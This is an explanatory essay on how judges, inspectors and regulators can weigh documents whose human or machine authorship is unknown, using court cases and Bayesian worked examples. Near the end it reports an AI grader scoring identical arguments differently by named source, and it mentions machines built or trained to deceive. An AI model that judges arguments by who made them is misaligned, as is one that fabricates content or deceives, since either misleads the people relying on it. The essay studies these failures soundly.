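# How decision makers should weigh evidence of uncertain human or machine origin

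## What makes the origin of a document uncertain

A document's origin is the person, machine or mixture of the two that composed it. Evidence of uncertain origin is information in a document whose reader cannot tell whether a person or a machine wrote it. The reader may be a judge, a safety inspector, an intelligence analyst or a regulator. People in these jobs dealt with anonymous letters and forgeries long before computers. Generative AI, meaning software such as ChatGPT that writes fluent text on request, has added another difficulty, because a person can sign a report that a machine drafted or have a machine rewrite their own words, and the finished page may look the same in either case.

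When the Nebraska Supreme Court decided the criminal appeal *State v. Smith* on December 4, 2026, it made no finding about how citations to two nonexistent cases got into a lawyer's brief. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026), which relies on pages 913–914 of the printed opinion, the lawyer conceded that the cases were fictitious and that she had not checked enough. She could not explain how they got there, but said that "no generative artificial intelligence was used to write" that section of the brief. The court removed the two citations and the arguments attached to them, and referred the matter to its disciplinary counsel. It repeated that lawyers must verify their filings whether or not they use AI.

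The denial is limited evidence because nobody confirmed it independently and it covers only the writing of the section. A person could type every sentence of a brief and still include an invented case from a research tool or a colleague's memo.

The court could leave all this open because a citation is easy to check. Someone can look for the case, and the result is the same whether a person or a machine made it up. Few documents are as easy to check. When a night-shift worker reports a near miss, or a neighbor complains about a smell, there may be nothing to look up. The reader then has to rely on the source, so it matters whether that source was a person or a machine.

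The same court, the Nebraska Supreme Court, had faced a worse brief in March 2026 in *Prososki v. Regan*, a divorce appeal. The opposing side asserted that generative AI had produced numerous nonexistent or inaccurate citations and quotations. The lawyer denied using AI despite 57 errors in 63 citations, according to News Channel Nebraska's *Nebraska attorney faces suspension over alleged AI use* (2026). The court found that his explanations "lack credibility", according to Mealey's *Nebraska High Court Sanctions Lawyer; Explanation For Errors 'Lacks Credibility'* (2026). It struck the whole brief, dismissed the appeal and referred him for discipline. Divorce.law, a marketing site that cites the Omaha television station WOWT, adds that he later admitted in an affidavit to using a generative AI tool. The sourcing for this admission is thin. If the report is right, it is a reason to give such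 denials little weight, though it is almost no evidence about the lawyer in *Smith*.

When a document's origin is unknown, readers tend to assume one. The Nebraska court described the *Prososki* brief as "potentially AI-generated", but the headline of Nebraska Public Media's *Nebraska Supreme Court blasts AI-authored court filings, recommends discipline* (2026) omitted "potentially". Something similar happened to *Smith* within days, when Axis Intelligence, which publishes a tracker of AI failures, listed the case among 48 documented incidents. The entry named generative AI as the system involved, although it correctly recorded the lawyer's denial. Newsroom America pointed out that the company's own method excludes judgments that identify false citations without establishing their origin.

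Errors like this one can also distort the totals. OPB's *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations* (2026) reports researchers' estimate of more than 1,000 cases with inaccuracies due to AI tools. Such a count leaves out fabrications that nobody caught and may include some whose origin nobody established.

### Composition, authenticity and truth

Part of the trouble is that people take the answer to one question about a document as settling another. Origin is who composed the document, authenticity is whether it is what someone claims it to be, and truth is whether its content is correct. In *Smith*, the brief was authentic, since the lawyer had filed it as her own and did not disown it, but part of its content was false and its origin remained unknown.

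Whether a document is genuine, whether its contents are true and whether a machine wrote it are separate questions. Suppose a tenant forges a letter from her landlord admitting that the boiler has no safety certificate, and the boiler in fact has none. The letter is fake, but what it states is true. If an engineer misreads a gauge and signs a report that a bridge is sound, the report is genuine but wrong. A machine-written document can also be both genuine and accurate, as when an AI system drafts the minutes of a meeting and the chair checks them line by line, finds them accurate and adopts them as the official record.

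The federal district court in Nebraska treats a brief's origin and its accuracy separately. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray's tracker of court rules on AI, each brief needs a certificate stating either that no generative AI program was used in the drafting or that a human signatory verified all the generated text. A lawyer could truthfully certify that no AI was used in a brief full of mistakes, but the court separately expects every party to verify its filings. Similarly, Nebraska's state supreme court said in *Prososki* that lawyers' duties are the same "whether using AI or not" (quoted by the website Legal AI Governance).

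### What the reader of a mixed document cannot see

A mixed-origin document is one that a person and a machine composed between them. The mixture takes several forms, and each hides something different.

In the mildest case, a person writes a text and asks an AI system to polish it, and the reader sees only the polished version. For example, a technician might type "valve maybe open when I got there, not sure" and get back "The valve was open on arrival," which drops the doubt. The technician knows what they meant and may not notice the change, but an investigator who has only the second sentence will take it for a firm observation.

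When a machine drafts a document and a person edits and signs it, readers can't see how thoroughly the person checked it. The signature looks the same whether the signatory spent an hour with the underlying files or ten seconds scrolling. Asking the signatory may not help much. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions by the legal researcher Charlotin, includes the case of a Florida lawyer whose filings contained fictitious citations. The lawyer told a grievance committee that he "may have used artificial intelligence" in preparing them. The federal court for the Middle District of Florida suspended him from practice there for a year. He was the person best placed to know the origin of those filings, but he gave no firm answer, either because he had forgotten or because he was being careful.

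An AI summary of a human record is harder to read safely because it seems to carry the record's authority. A defense lawyer in New Mexico used ChatGPT to summarize the trial of a client whose murder conviction he was appealing. Scarcella (2026) reported for Reuters, in *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal*, that the resulting brief contained invented police testimony from what the state's supreme court called "wholly fabricated witnesses". The court fined the lawyer $5,000 and held him in contempt. He said it was an honest mistake and that he had not understood how far AI could "hallucinate" facts.

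Someone reading only that brief would have had no reason to doubt the witnesses, since briefs ordinarily describe trial witnesses. The remedy was to check the transcript, but such checks catch inventions more reliably than omissions. A reader can search the record for any witness the summary names, but will notice that a real witness is missing only by reading the whole record.

The most extreme case is a wholly fabricated document, such as a ruling that no judge issued, which a reader may be unable to detect from the page alone. Pilger (2026), in *Fake emails. Fake ruling. Fake appeals opinion*, reported the disbarment of a lawyer in Lincoln, Nebraska, who had lied to a client and fabricated legal documents in a case about disability benefits. People forged documents for centuries without AI, so proof that a ruling is fake doesn't establish whether a person or a machine wrote it. Decision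 makers can check a document with its supposed issuer, since a court can confirm whether it ever decided the case.

Documents can combine these forms. A worker's note may go through a polishing tool, then into an AI summary of forty such notes, then into a draft report that a manager signs. Each step hides the one before it unless somebody keeps a provenance record, a stored history of how people and software made and changed the document, such as saved drafts or logs.

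### Prior odds, likelihood ratio and discounting

A reader who cannot establish a document's origin still has to decide how far to believe it, and simple arithmetic helps. Suppose a fire inspector receives an unsigned letter alleging that a warehouse blocks its emergency exits. She knows from past inspections that about 20 in every 100 warehouses of this type do so. Her prior odds, the odds that the claim is true before she considers the letter, are therefore 20 to 80, or 1 to 4.

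Next she needs the likelihood ratio. This is the probability of receiving this report if the claim is true, divided by the probability of receiving it if the claim is false. Say that 30 in 100 warehouses with blocked exits draw such a letter, from a worried employee perhaps, while 5 in 100 with clear exits draw one anyway, from someone mistaken or spiteful. The ratio is 30 divided by 5, which is 6. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds:

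1/4 × 6 = 6/4

Odds of 6 to 4 are a probability of 60%. Counting gives the same answer. Among 100 warehouses, the 20 with blocked exits produce 6 letters and the 80 with clear exits produce 4, so 6 of the 10 letters are right.

The 5 in 100 is the false-report rate, the probability that a source asserts a claim when the claim is false. The 30 in 100 is the probability that it asserts a claim when the claim is true, and the two figures together describe the source's reliability. Suppose the inspector learns that rival firms have begun using chatbots to write convincing complaints against one another, and she cannot tell which letters these are. She estimates that 15 in 100 warehouses with clear exits now draw a letter, and for simplicity she keeps the 30 in 100 unchanged. The ratio falls to 30 divided by 15, which is 2. The new odds are 2 to 4, a probability of about 33%, which means that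 6 of every 18 letters are now right.

That adjustment is called discounting. It moves a report's likelihood ratio toward 1, the value at which the report doesn't change the reader's beliefs, because the source may be unreliable. The inspector discounted the letter without deciding who wrote it. She needed to estimate how often letters like it arrive when the exits are clear, and the possibility that a machine wrote it mattered only because it changed that estimate.

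General doubt about a source can lower the ratio to 1 but not below it. At 1, the inspector's estimate returns to her initial 20%. It should fall below 20% only if the letter is more likely to arrive when the exits are clear than when they are blocked. This can happen, for example if a rival is known to send invented complaints about well-run firms, but she would need a more specific reason to think so than the possibility that a machine wrote the letter.

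### Admissibility, weight and the cost of going too far

Courts decide separately whether a tribunal may consider a piece of evidence at all (admissibility) and how much it should count (weight). In a typical jury trial, the judge rules on admissibility and the jurors decide the weight, so a judge may admit a letter that the jurors then disbelieve completely. Excluding an item has the same effect on the verdict as giving it a likelihood ratio of 1, whatever its real value. Because a brief is argument rather than evidence, the court in *Smith* struck passages instead of excluding an exhibit. Many inspectors and analysts make no admissibility decision and can only decide how much weight to give each item they receive.

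The inspector could go wrong by ignoring origin. If she kept using a ratio of 6 after the chatbot complaints began, she would expect about 11 of her 18 letters to be right but find only 6. A reader who treats a summary like the New Mexico one as the transcript makes a cruder error, because they count witnesses who never existed.

Throwing out every letter that might be machine-written would be just as much a mistake. She would discard all 18 letters, including the 6 that were right. Her estimate for each warehouse would stay at 20% when the evidence supported 33%, and six warehouses with blocked fire exits might go uninspected as a result.

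Decision makers can respond proportionately, between those errors. In *Smith*, the Nebraska court removed two citations and the arguments attached to them. In *Prososki*, where 57 of 63 citations had errors, it struck the whole brief. Those orders also dealt with the lawyers' conduct, so they are an imperfect model for weighing evidence, but the court sensibly took out more where more was wrong.

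The inspector's calculation also leaves out that people would learn to exploit automatic rejection. Anyone can allege that a machine wrote a document, and the allegation is often hard to disprove. A warehouse owner with blocked exits could get a complaint about them rejected just by saying it read like something from a chatbot.

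## How to calculate the weight of a report when its author is unknown

The fire inspector's false-report rate was a guess that covered both letters from employees and letters from rival firms using software. A reader who knows something about each kind of author can calculate the rate instead of guessing it. The calculation is short, but several of the results are counterintuitive.

### The testimony formula

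Usually the reader has only a report of an event, which is different from the event itself. Schum and Martin, in *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence*, complain that confusing the two has caused "no end of difficulties" in studies of witnesses. A person may report something that never happened, so the reader has to allow for both the possibility that the event happened and the possibility that it didn't.

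The physicist D'Agostini (2010), in *A defense of Columbo*, an essay on the reasoning of a television detective, sets this out as a sum. If H is whatever the reader wants to know, then:

P(report given H) = P(report given event) × P(event given H) + P(report given no event) × P(no event given H)

The reader works out the same sum assuming H is false. The likelihood ratio is the sum assuming H is true divided by the sum assuming H is false.

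D'Agostini's example uses two kinds of box. One kind holds only white balls, and the other holds one white ball and twelve black ones. Drawing a white ball from an unmarked box gives a likelihood ratio of 13 in favor of the all-white kind. Now suppose a collaborator draws the ball out of sight and rolls a die. He reports the wrong color if the die shows a six and the true color otherwise. If the box is all white, the probability that he reports "white" is 5/6. If it is the other kind, he reports "white" either truthfully (1/13 × 5/6) or falsely (12/13 × 1/6), which adds up to 17/78, or about 0.22. The one-in-six chance of a false report therefore lowers the ratio from 13 to about 3.8.

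When the reader only wants to know whether the event happened, H is the event, and the sum reduces to the two rates used in the warehouse example.

### When the author may be a person or a tool

Suppose a regulator opens a plant's maintenance file and finds the entry "safety valve tested". Inspectors fill in half of the files. A drafting tool fills in the other half, and it tends to write whatever entry is likely given the maintenance schedule. Nothing in the file shows whether an inspector or the tool wrote this entry.

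All the figures here are invented. When someone has tested a valve, an inspector enters "tested" 80% of the time and otherwise leaves the entry out. When nobody has tested it, an inspector enters "tested" 8% of the time, perhaps by confusing two valves. That is a ratio of 10. The tool's figures are 80% and 40%, a ratio of 2. Before reading the entry, the regulator puts the probability that a person filled in the file, which we can call q, at 0.5. She also thinks it equally likely that someone did or did not test the valve. In 1,000 such files she should expect these numbers of "tested" entries:

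| Who filled in the file | Valve tested (500 files) | Valve not tested (500 files) |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector | 200 | 20 |
| Tool | 200 | 100 |
| Total | 400 | 120 |

The probability of a "tested" entry is 400/500, or 0.80, if someone tested the valve and 120/500, or 0.24, if nobody did. The ratio is 0.80 divided by 0.24, or 3.3. Of the 520 entries, 400 are right, so the probability that someone tested this valve is 77%. For any value of q the formula is:

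ratio = [q × 0.80 + (1 − q) × 0.80] / [q × 0.08 + (1 − q) × 0.40]

The reader has to average the probabilities of receiving the report over the possible authors before calculating the ratio. Simply averaging the two ratios, 10 and 2, gives 6 and a probability of 86%, which is too high because the tool writes 100 of the 120 false entries but fills in only half the files. To average the ratios correctly, the reader must weight each one by its author's share of the false entries, and 1/6 × 10 + 5/6 × 2 comes to 3.3 again.

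For the same reason, a small chance of a bad author lowers the ratio more than its size suggests. If the regulator were 90% sure that a person had filled in the file, the ratio would be 7.1, compared with 10 if she were certain.

The entry is also evidence about its author. Inspectors wrote 220 of the 520 "tested" entries, so after reading one the regulator should lower q from 0.50 to 0.42. Anyone who then runs an AI detector on the entry should start from 0.42. The shift is larger when the claim is less likely. If only one valve in ten had been tested, the same entry would lower q to 0.26, because most "tested" entries would then be false and the tool writes most of the false ones. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) study how the source affects the way people take the message and how the message affects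 the way they see the source.

The false-report rate in these calculations is the rate for the particular claim being weighed. *A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events* (Palonen, 2016) takes this point from the philosopher John Earman. Suppose a newspaper prints the wrong winning lottery ticket 10% of the time. The chance that it wrongly names John Doe's ticket is much less than 10%, because a mistake could have landed on any of a million others. A report that he won can therefore be believable even though his winning was very unlikely.

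A tool that supplies expected entries makes the opposite mistake. Its errors are concentrated in the entry that the reader also expects, so its unexpected entries are stronger evidence. If every file must contain either "tested" or "not tested", the tool's "tested" has a ratio of 2 in favor of a test, while its "not tested" has a ratio of 3 in favor of no test (60% against 20%).

### The ceiling that forgery sets

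Suppose a forger supplies the report in 1% of files and always asserts the claim, whether or not it is true. If the claim is false, the reader still receives such a report at least 1% of the time. If the claim is true, she receives one at most 100% of the time. The likelihood ratio therefore cannot exceed 1/0.01 = 100, however careful the honest authors are.

The possibility of a forger hardly affects weak evidence, but it can greatly reduce the weight of strong evidence. The ratio for the inspector's "tested" entry falls only from 10 to 9. If honest laboratory staff issue a certificate for 80% of tested valves and wrongly for only one untested valve in 10,000, the certificate's ratio falls from 8,000 without the forger to 79 with him.

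D'Agostini derives the same limit slightly differently. He divides the probability that a witness reports an event falsely by the probability that the witness reports it correctly, and calls the result the "lie factor". A report's weight cannot exceed 1 divided by the lie factor, even if the event itself would settle the matter. He considers a lie factor of one in a hundred or one in a thousand already generous to the witness in many practical settings.

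The ceiling matters most for surprising claims. If the prior odds are 1 to 1,000, a document with a ceiling of 100 can raise them to at most 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%. A longer report or a better letterhead won't raise the ceiling if the forger can produce those too, but checking with the supposed issuer will. If that check catches nine forgeries in ten, the forger's share falls from 1% to 0.1% and the ceiling rises to 1,000.

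### When origin depends on the truth

The calculation so far assumes that the author's identity is unrelated to whether the claim is true. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, defend that assumption for ordinary cases. They point out that whether vaccines cause autism has no effect on the character of the acquaintance who posts about it. The assumption is reasonable for facts about nature but a poor one for forgery, because a plant manager who has a genuine test record has no need of a fake one.

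Suppose again that 1% of the files for 1,000 valves, 10 in all, contain forged certificates, and that 900 of the valves have been tested. If forgers worked at random, about nine of the ten forgeries would be for tested valves and would do little harm. If they forge only where the test is missing, all ten are for the 100 untested valves, so one untested valve in ten has a certificate and the ceiling is 10 instead of 100. The ceiling depends on the forgery rate among false claims, but people usually hear the rate among all documents.

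Honest use of a tool can create the same dependence. Suppose inspectors fill in the file themselves when they have visited the plant and leave it to the tool when they haven't, so that they fill in 70% of the files for tested valves and 30% of those for untested ones. With the earlier rates, a "tested" entry from an unknown author has a ratio of 2.6, down from 3.3. If the author is known, the ratio is 23 for an inspector's entry and 0.86 for the tool's, so the tool's entry counts slightly against the claim. The tool still writes "tested" twice as often for tested valves as for untested ones, but its use suggests that nobody visited the plant, and a ratio below 1 needs a specific reason like that.

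Dependence can also add weight. Schum and Martin's equations confirm the common view that testimony against a witness's own preferences deserves extra credit. For example, a manager's report that his own staff skipped a test deserves extra credit because few managers would write that if it were false.

A reader still has to apply the same estimates to everybody. *Modelling Competing Legal Arguments using Bayesian Model Comparison and Averaging* (2019) treats prosecution and defense as rival probability models, but gives a source the same credibility in both because the same fact-finder is judging it. A regulator who suspects the tool has to suspect it equally whether an entry helps or hurts the plant.

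### Breaking a report into links

The 8% and 40% summarize many things that could go wrong. *Knowledge, probability, and credibility* (1989), by the evidence theorist David Schum, separates them by treating a witness's credibility as a chain of inferences. Secular Frontier's *How to Think about Historical Evidence about Anything, Part 1* (2016) describes three links. The reader asks whether the witness believed what she said, then whether she based that belief on what she observed rather than on what she expected or wanted, and then whether her senses were accurate.

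An inspector's entry can fail at any of these links. The drafting tool's entry has none of them, because the tool received no data from the valve. Its entry depends on the maintenance schedule, so it is informative only to the extent that staff follow the schedule. If the tool also read a pressure sensor, a chain would run from the valve to the sensor, the log and the draft, and the reader could examine each step.

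The chain also continues from whether the valve was tested to whether it is sound, which is presumably what the regulator wants to know. Suppose staff have tested 90% of sound valves and 30% of faulty ones. If the regulator knew for certain that someone had tested this valve, the likelihood ratio in favour of soundness would be 3. With only an entry from an unknown author, D'Agostini's sum gives the entry a probability of 0.744 if the valve is sound and 0.408 if it is faulty, a ratio of 1.8.

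Schum and Martin point out that the rarity of an event matters as well as its ratio. Suppose staff carry out an optional second test on 9% of sound valves and 3% of faulty ones. The ratio is still 3 if the reader knows the test took place. But if the same mixture of authors reports it with the same error rates, the ratio of the entry falls to 1.1, because most such entries would be false.

A second-hand report adds links to the chain of inference. Schum and Martin ask whether the original speaker observed the event and whether she said anything about it, since the person passing it on may have invented her statement. The same two questions apply to an AI summary of an inspector's notes. In the New Mexico murder appeal, the answer to the second question was no, because the witnesses were invented.

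### Learning how reliable a source is

The regulator in the valve example knew both authors' error rates. Readers often don't know these rates, and philosophers have built models that estimate a source's reliability from its reports and use that estimate to interpret the same reports.

In Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann's 2003 model, a source is either perfectly reliable or a randomizer, whose answers have no connection with the truth. Suppose a reader thinks these equally likely, expects a randomizer to assert the claim half the time, and gives the claim a 10% chance of being true. In 100 such cases, the 50 reliable sources assert the claim 5 times and the 50 randomizers assert it 25 times. Because the claim seemed unlikely, one report lowers the probability that the source is reliable from 50% to 17%, but it still raises the probability of the claim from 10% to 25%. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch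 tested the model and found support for it as a description of how people revise their trust.

Erik Olsson's 2011 model allows for a source that is consistently wrong. The reader spreads probability over every degree of reliability, from always right through no better than chance to always wrong, and updates the whole distribution after each report.

Merdes and colleagues ran both models in simulations. Each simulated reader received ten reports from one source and revised both her belief in the claim and her trust in the source. A comparison reader kept her trust fixed at 0.66. When the readers began with no idea whether the claim was true, those who revised their trust were barely more accurate than the comparison reader. They also failed to discover that a source was consistently wrong, even in Olsson's model, which can represent such a source. They began with mild trust and could judge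 the source only by whether its reports agreed with what they already believed, and a consistently wrong source's reports agree with one another. Telling the readers how often claims of this kind are true helped those using Olsson's model when the source was bad, but made them worse in some cases when it was good.

Merdes and colleagues contrast this with learning from outcomes, where the reader compares past reports with what turned out to be true. The regulator will therefore learn more about the file by testing some of the valves than by reading more entries.

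Both models assume a single source, but the author of a maintenance file of unknown origin may change from one entry to the next. If an inspector wrote some entries and the tool wrote others, the inspector's good record would add weight to the tool's entries. The original form of Bovens and Hartmann's model also risks the opposite error. It assumes that reliable sources never make mistakes, so a single contradiction would prove that the source is a randomizer and make every entry worthless as evidence, including the inspector's.

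A long run of consistent entries can mislead too. Palonen calculates what to believe when many people have reported an ordinary event and one person reports an unusual one. If the ordinary events were known facts, the probability of the unusual one would shrink toward zero as they accumulated. When there are only reports, that probability settles at about 50%, because the many consistent reports suggest that the reporters are accurate. But Palonen assumes that mistakes are equally likely in both directions. A tool that enters "tested" by default will produce a perfectly consistent file whether or not its entries are accurate, so the consistency is weak evidence of the tool's reliability.

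### Shafer's discounting and "don't know"

All these methods produce a single probability, but Glenn Shafer's *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* (1976) allows a reader to leave some of her belief uncommitted. His rule for an unreliable source is to choose a discount rate, reduce every belief that the report supports by that proportion, and assign the amount removed to "don't know".

Suppose the regulator discounts the valve entry by 30%. She puts 0.70 on "tested", nothing on "not tested" and 0.30 on "don't know". She concludes that the evidence supports "tested" to a degree of at least 70%, and possibly up to 100%, because the 30% she withheld does not count against the claim.

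*The application of Dempster-Shafer theory* covers the general method that Shafer developed from the work of the statistician Arthur Dempster. It separates the balance of the evidence, meaning which way it points, from its weight, meaning how much good evidence there is. A single probability doesn't show this difference, because 50% could come from a hundred careful tests that split evenly or from no information at all. Haenni and Hartmann apply the theory to reports from unreliable sources.

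The two approaches can give the same answer if the regulator has prior odds. She can combine those odds with the discounted report using Dempster's rule, which multiplies compatible beliefs and drops contradictory combinations. "Tested" is compatible with all of the report's belief, and "not tested" only with the 0.30 on "don't know", so even odds become 1 to 0.30, a probability of 77%. This matches the earlier answer because a 30% discount has the same effect as a ratio of 3.3. Likewise, a 1% discount has the same effect as a ratio of 100, the forger's ceiling.

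The withheld belief therefore makes a practical difference mainly when the reader has no prior odds, and it needs care there. A report discounted by 1% gives 99% support to its claim, even if the claim had a prior probability of one in a thousand. Reading that figure as a probability would be a serious mistake, because the probability is about 9% once the prior odds are included. The rule also can't represent a report that counts against its own claim, such as the tool's entry when its use is a sign that nobody visited the plant.

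### How fixed assumptions block correction

A reader can learn from reports only if her starting assumptions leave room for it. If the regulator sets q at exactly 1, she gives the tool a probability of zero, and no entry can raise it, because zero multiplied by anything is still zero. She will keep treating every "tested" as an inspector's.

Less extreme assumptions can harden in the same way. Asher and Hunter (2021), in *Interpretive Blindness*, describe a reader who relies on one source and judges it by what it publishes. She starts 60% confident that the source is trustworthy. She gives what it publishes a probability of 0.8 if the source is trustworthy and 0.2 if it isn't. Each new instalment multiplies her odds by four, so her confidence rises to 86%, then 96%, then 99%, though she has checked nothing. Asher and Hunter note that the instalments may repeat earlier content, in which case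 multiplying is a mistake because repetition is not new evidence.

Asher and Hunter then prove the stronger result that a reader who updates only on her trusted source, and who takes whatever it leaves out to be probably false, eventually gives no weight to contrary evidence. If the source also has a reply to every criticism, nobody can argue her out of this, because she can reject each objection for a reason the source has supplied. They propose that she adopt a rule of discounting a source's attacks on its rivals before she has made up her mind. Their proofs also assume that she can learn the facts only through testimony, so a regulator who can have the valve tested is in a better position.

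In the same way, readers can fail to learn how reliable a source is. Someone convinced that machine-written entries are worthless will discard them without checking. In the valve example, that reader would never learn that 200 of the tool's 300 "tested" entries were right, so her opinion of the tool would not change.

### Working without exact numbers

Real regulators don't have numbers like the 40% rate at which a tool writes false entries, and precise arithmetic on guesses can look more authoritative than it should. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* mentions critics who object to quantifying justice in general.

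D'Agostini argues that rough numbers are enough for most purposes. To find out how strongly an expert believes a claim, he suggests asking her to choose between two imaginary bets, one that the claim is true and one that a ball drawn from a box with 90 white balls in 100 will be white. If she has no preference, her probability is about 90%. The reader then varies each estimate over a believable range and sees how much the result changes. The table does this for the valve entry, changing one figure at a time and starting each time from even odds.

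| Estimate | Range tried | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a person filled in the file (q) | 0.25 to 0.75 | 2.5 to 5.0 | 71% to 83% |
| Tool's false-report rate | 0.60 to 0.20 | 2.4 to 5.7 | 70% to 85% |
| Inspectors' false-report rate | 0.16 to 0.04 | 2.9 to 3.6 | 74% to 78% |

If all three estimates are wrong in the same direction, the probability could be as low as 62% or as high as 91%. The inspectors' error rate hardly affects the result, so it isn't worth arguing about. Most of the uncertainty comes from the tool's error rate and how often staff use the tool.

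Bovens and Hartmann's *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* proposes a rule for readers who know only that a source is better than a randomizer. The reader treats every pair of true-report and false-report rates that meets this condition as equally plausible, and averages the resulting probabilities. For one report of a claim with even odds, this gives 69%. Strictly, the reader should average the rates before dividing, as with the valve entry. The average rates are 2/3 and 1/3, which give a ratio of 2 and a probability of 67%.

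Liberatore (2022), in *Belief merging in absence of reliability information*, is more cautious. He argues that ignorance doesn't justify treating sources as equally reliable, and accepts only conclusions that hold under every possible assumption about their reliability. If the ratio for the valve entry could be anything from 1 to 10, the regulator could conclude only that the probability of a test is between 50% and 91%.

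Breaking the calculation into parts seems to help even when the inputs are guesses. Schum and Martin had 20 people assess the evidence in invented criminal cases. When participants judged each piece of testimony as a whole, they often gave a contradiction no weight or even counted it as support for the testimony it contradicted. When the same people estimated the separate probabilities and the researchers combined them by formula, that error disappeared. The group was small and the cases were artificial, but the finding supports asking experts to estimate the parts and then combining their estimates mathematically.

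The decision determines how precise the numbers must be. If the regulator orders a new test whenever the probability is below 95%, she would order one for every row of the table and needs no better estimate. If her threshold is 75%, the tool's error rate could change her decision, and unlike an inspector's, that rate is easy to measure. She can run the tool on 50 files for valves that she knows nobody has tested and count the "tested" entries. If there are 20, the usual 95% interval for the rate runs from about 28% to 54%, which puts the probability for her valve between 72% and 82%. That range includes her threshold, and narrowing it enough would take several hundred more runs, so testing the valve would probably be cheaper.

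## When it matters whether a person wrote it

It matters to the regulator who filled in the valve's maintenance file only while she has to rely on that author's word. If she has the valve tested, the test shows whether it works, and the result would be the same if an inspector, a drafting tool or a forger had written the old entry.

Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, calls these two situations verification and testimony. In verification, the reader can inspect the grounds for a claim directly, as with a mathematical proof, and knowing the source adds nothing. In testimony she can't, so it matters who is speaking, what they could have known and what they stand to gain. Loi writes about how AI systems should treat sources, but the distinction holds for human readers too.

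### When a check makes origin irrelevant

Probability theory expresses the same idea as conditional independence. Origin drops out when:

P(claim given check and origin) = P(claim given check)

Once a reader knows the result of checking a claim, learning who wrote the document doesn't change how likely the claim is to be true. Philosophers say the check "screens off" the origin. Suppose an expense report gives a total of $41,300. Anyone can add up the column again, and if it comes to $41,300, it makes no difference whether an accountant or a chatbot added it first. The same is true of checking whether a cited case exists or whether a proof-checking program accepts a proof.

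But the check has to cover the claim the reader needs. Adding up the column shows the total is right but not that anyone bought the items. Finding a case in the law reports doesn't show that it supports the argument. Even with a computer-checked proof, someone has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the English sentence in the report.

The reader must also be able to check the argument. Someone who can't follow a structural calculation but finds it convincing is still trusting the author, or perhaps being persuaded by the writing. And an argument can be sound at every step but leave out contrary evidence. An expert is more likely to know of such evidence, so knowing that an expert wrote the argument still counts for a little even after the reader has followed all of it.

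Someone then has to do the checking. Quattrociocchi and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, warn that generative AI shifts the work of evaluation to the user and makes it easier to skip. *Beyond Epistemia* (2026), a reply, disputes their stage-by-stage comparison of human judgment with text generation but accepts the warning. If nobody looks up a citation, readers are in practice relying on testimony, however easy the citation would have been to check.

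### Partial checks

Most checks resolve only some of the uncertainty. In the valve example, the prior odds are even, and the entry has a likelihood ratio of 10 if an inspector wrote it or 2 if the tool did. The regulator now also looks at the automatic log of the rig that staff use to test valves. Suppose the log shows a matching test for 90% of tested valves and, because of mix-ups, for 2% of untested ones, regardless of whether an inspector or the tool filled in the file.

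| What the regulator finds | Probability of a test if an inspector wrote the entry | Probability of a test if the tool wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| She has only the entry | 91% | 67% |
| The log shows a matching test | 99.8% | 98.9% |
| The log shows no matching test | 51% | 17% |
| Conclusive proof of a test, such as a video | 100% | 100% |

Whether a person wrote the entry hardly matters if the log agrees with it. If the log contradicts it, authorship matters more than it did before the check, and the gap between the two columns grows from 24 percentage points to 34. The regulator should therefore try to establish origin mainly when a partial check has contradicted the document.

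These figures assume that errors in the log and the entry are independent. If the tool copies its entries from the log, its entry adds no evidence once she has read the log.

Many documents also mix the two kinds of claim. An engineer's report may contain a load calculation, which another engineer can redo, and the sentence "I saw a crack at the north bearing", which nobody can check after the repair. Loi recommends considering the source only when judging the parts that can't be checked, and showing readers which parts those are. Loi also separates three questions that readers tend to treat as one: whether the reasoning is good, whether the source is credible, and whether the named source wrote the text.

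AI systems that grade arguments also confuse an argument's authenticity with the quality of its reasoning. In a preregistered study, Loi gave several systems identical arguments under different names. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol gave a national-security argument an average of 0.36 when the name was CODEPINK, an anti-war group, and 0.64 when it was College Republicans. A civil-rights argument scored about the same under both names. In one written evaluation, a system questioned whether CODEPINK would have made the argument at all. That is a fair doubt about authenticity but no reason to mark down the reasoning. The study didn't test the arguments without a name, so it can't show whether one name lowered the score or the other raised it. The result is still a reason for caution at any agency that uses such a system to sort submissions.

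### What a witness supplies, and what a machine has instead

When a claim can't be checked, the reader depends on the witness having seen the event properly, remembered it, told the truth and described it clearly. Lawyers call the four ways this can go wrong the hearsay dangers. In "Machine Testimony" (*Yale Law Journal*, 2017), the legal scholar Andrea Roth argued that machines have comparable failings, which she calls "black box dangers": falsehood by design, inarticulateness and analytical error. Her examples are mostly instruments and forensic software from before ChatGPT, and they apply only partly to a drafting tool.

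A machine's counterpart to perception is measurement and analysis. An infrared breath tester has to distinguish drinking alcohol from similar-looking substances such as acetone, and a programming mistake that makes it confuse them is like bad eyesight in a person. Machines that learn from examples can also pick up false patterns. Roth imagines a camera system that learns from 300 street encounters to classify three handshakes in a row as a drug deal. The drafting tool has no counterpart to perception because it receives no data from the valve.

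Roth's claim that machines don't suffer memory loss is true of a breath tester's stored reading, but a language model is different. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) predicts that training on text preserves the general patterns of a practice more consistently than the exact words, who said them or where they came from. If so, a model is like a witness who knows how inspections usually go but can't recall any particular one.

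A machine has no wish to deceive, but people can build it to give false reports, as Volkswagen's engineers did when they programmed diesel cars to report misleading emissions during tests. Machines can also learn deceptive behavior. In one experiment that Roth cites, robots competing for food learned to suppress signals that would have led other robots to it.

Machines can fail at the last ability, clear description, as easily as people can. A witness who is "damn sure" may mean 80% sure, and a lawyer can find that out by asking. If diagnostic software gives a cause of death as "most likely", there may be nobody in the courtroom who knows what probability its designers attached to the phrase. An accurate thermometer in front of an air duct can still mislead anyone who takes its reading for the temperature of the room.

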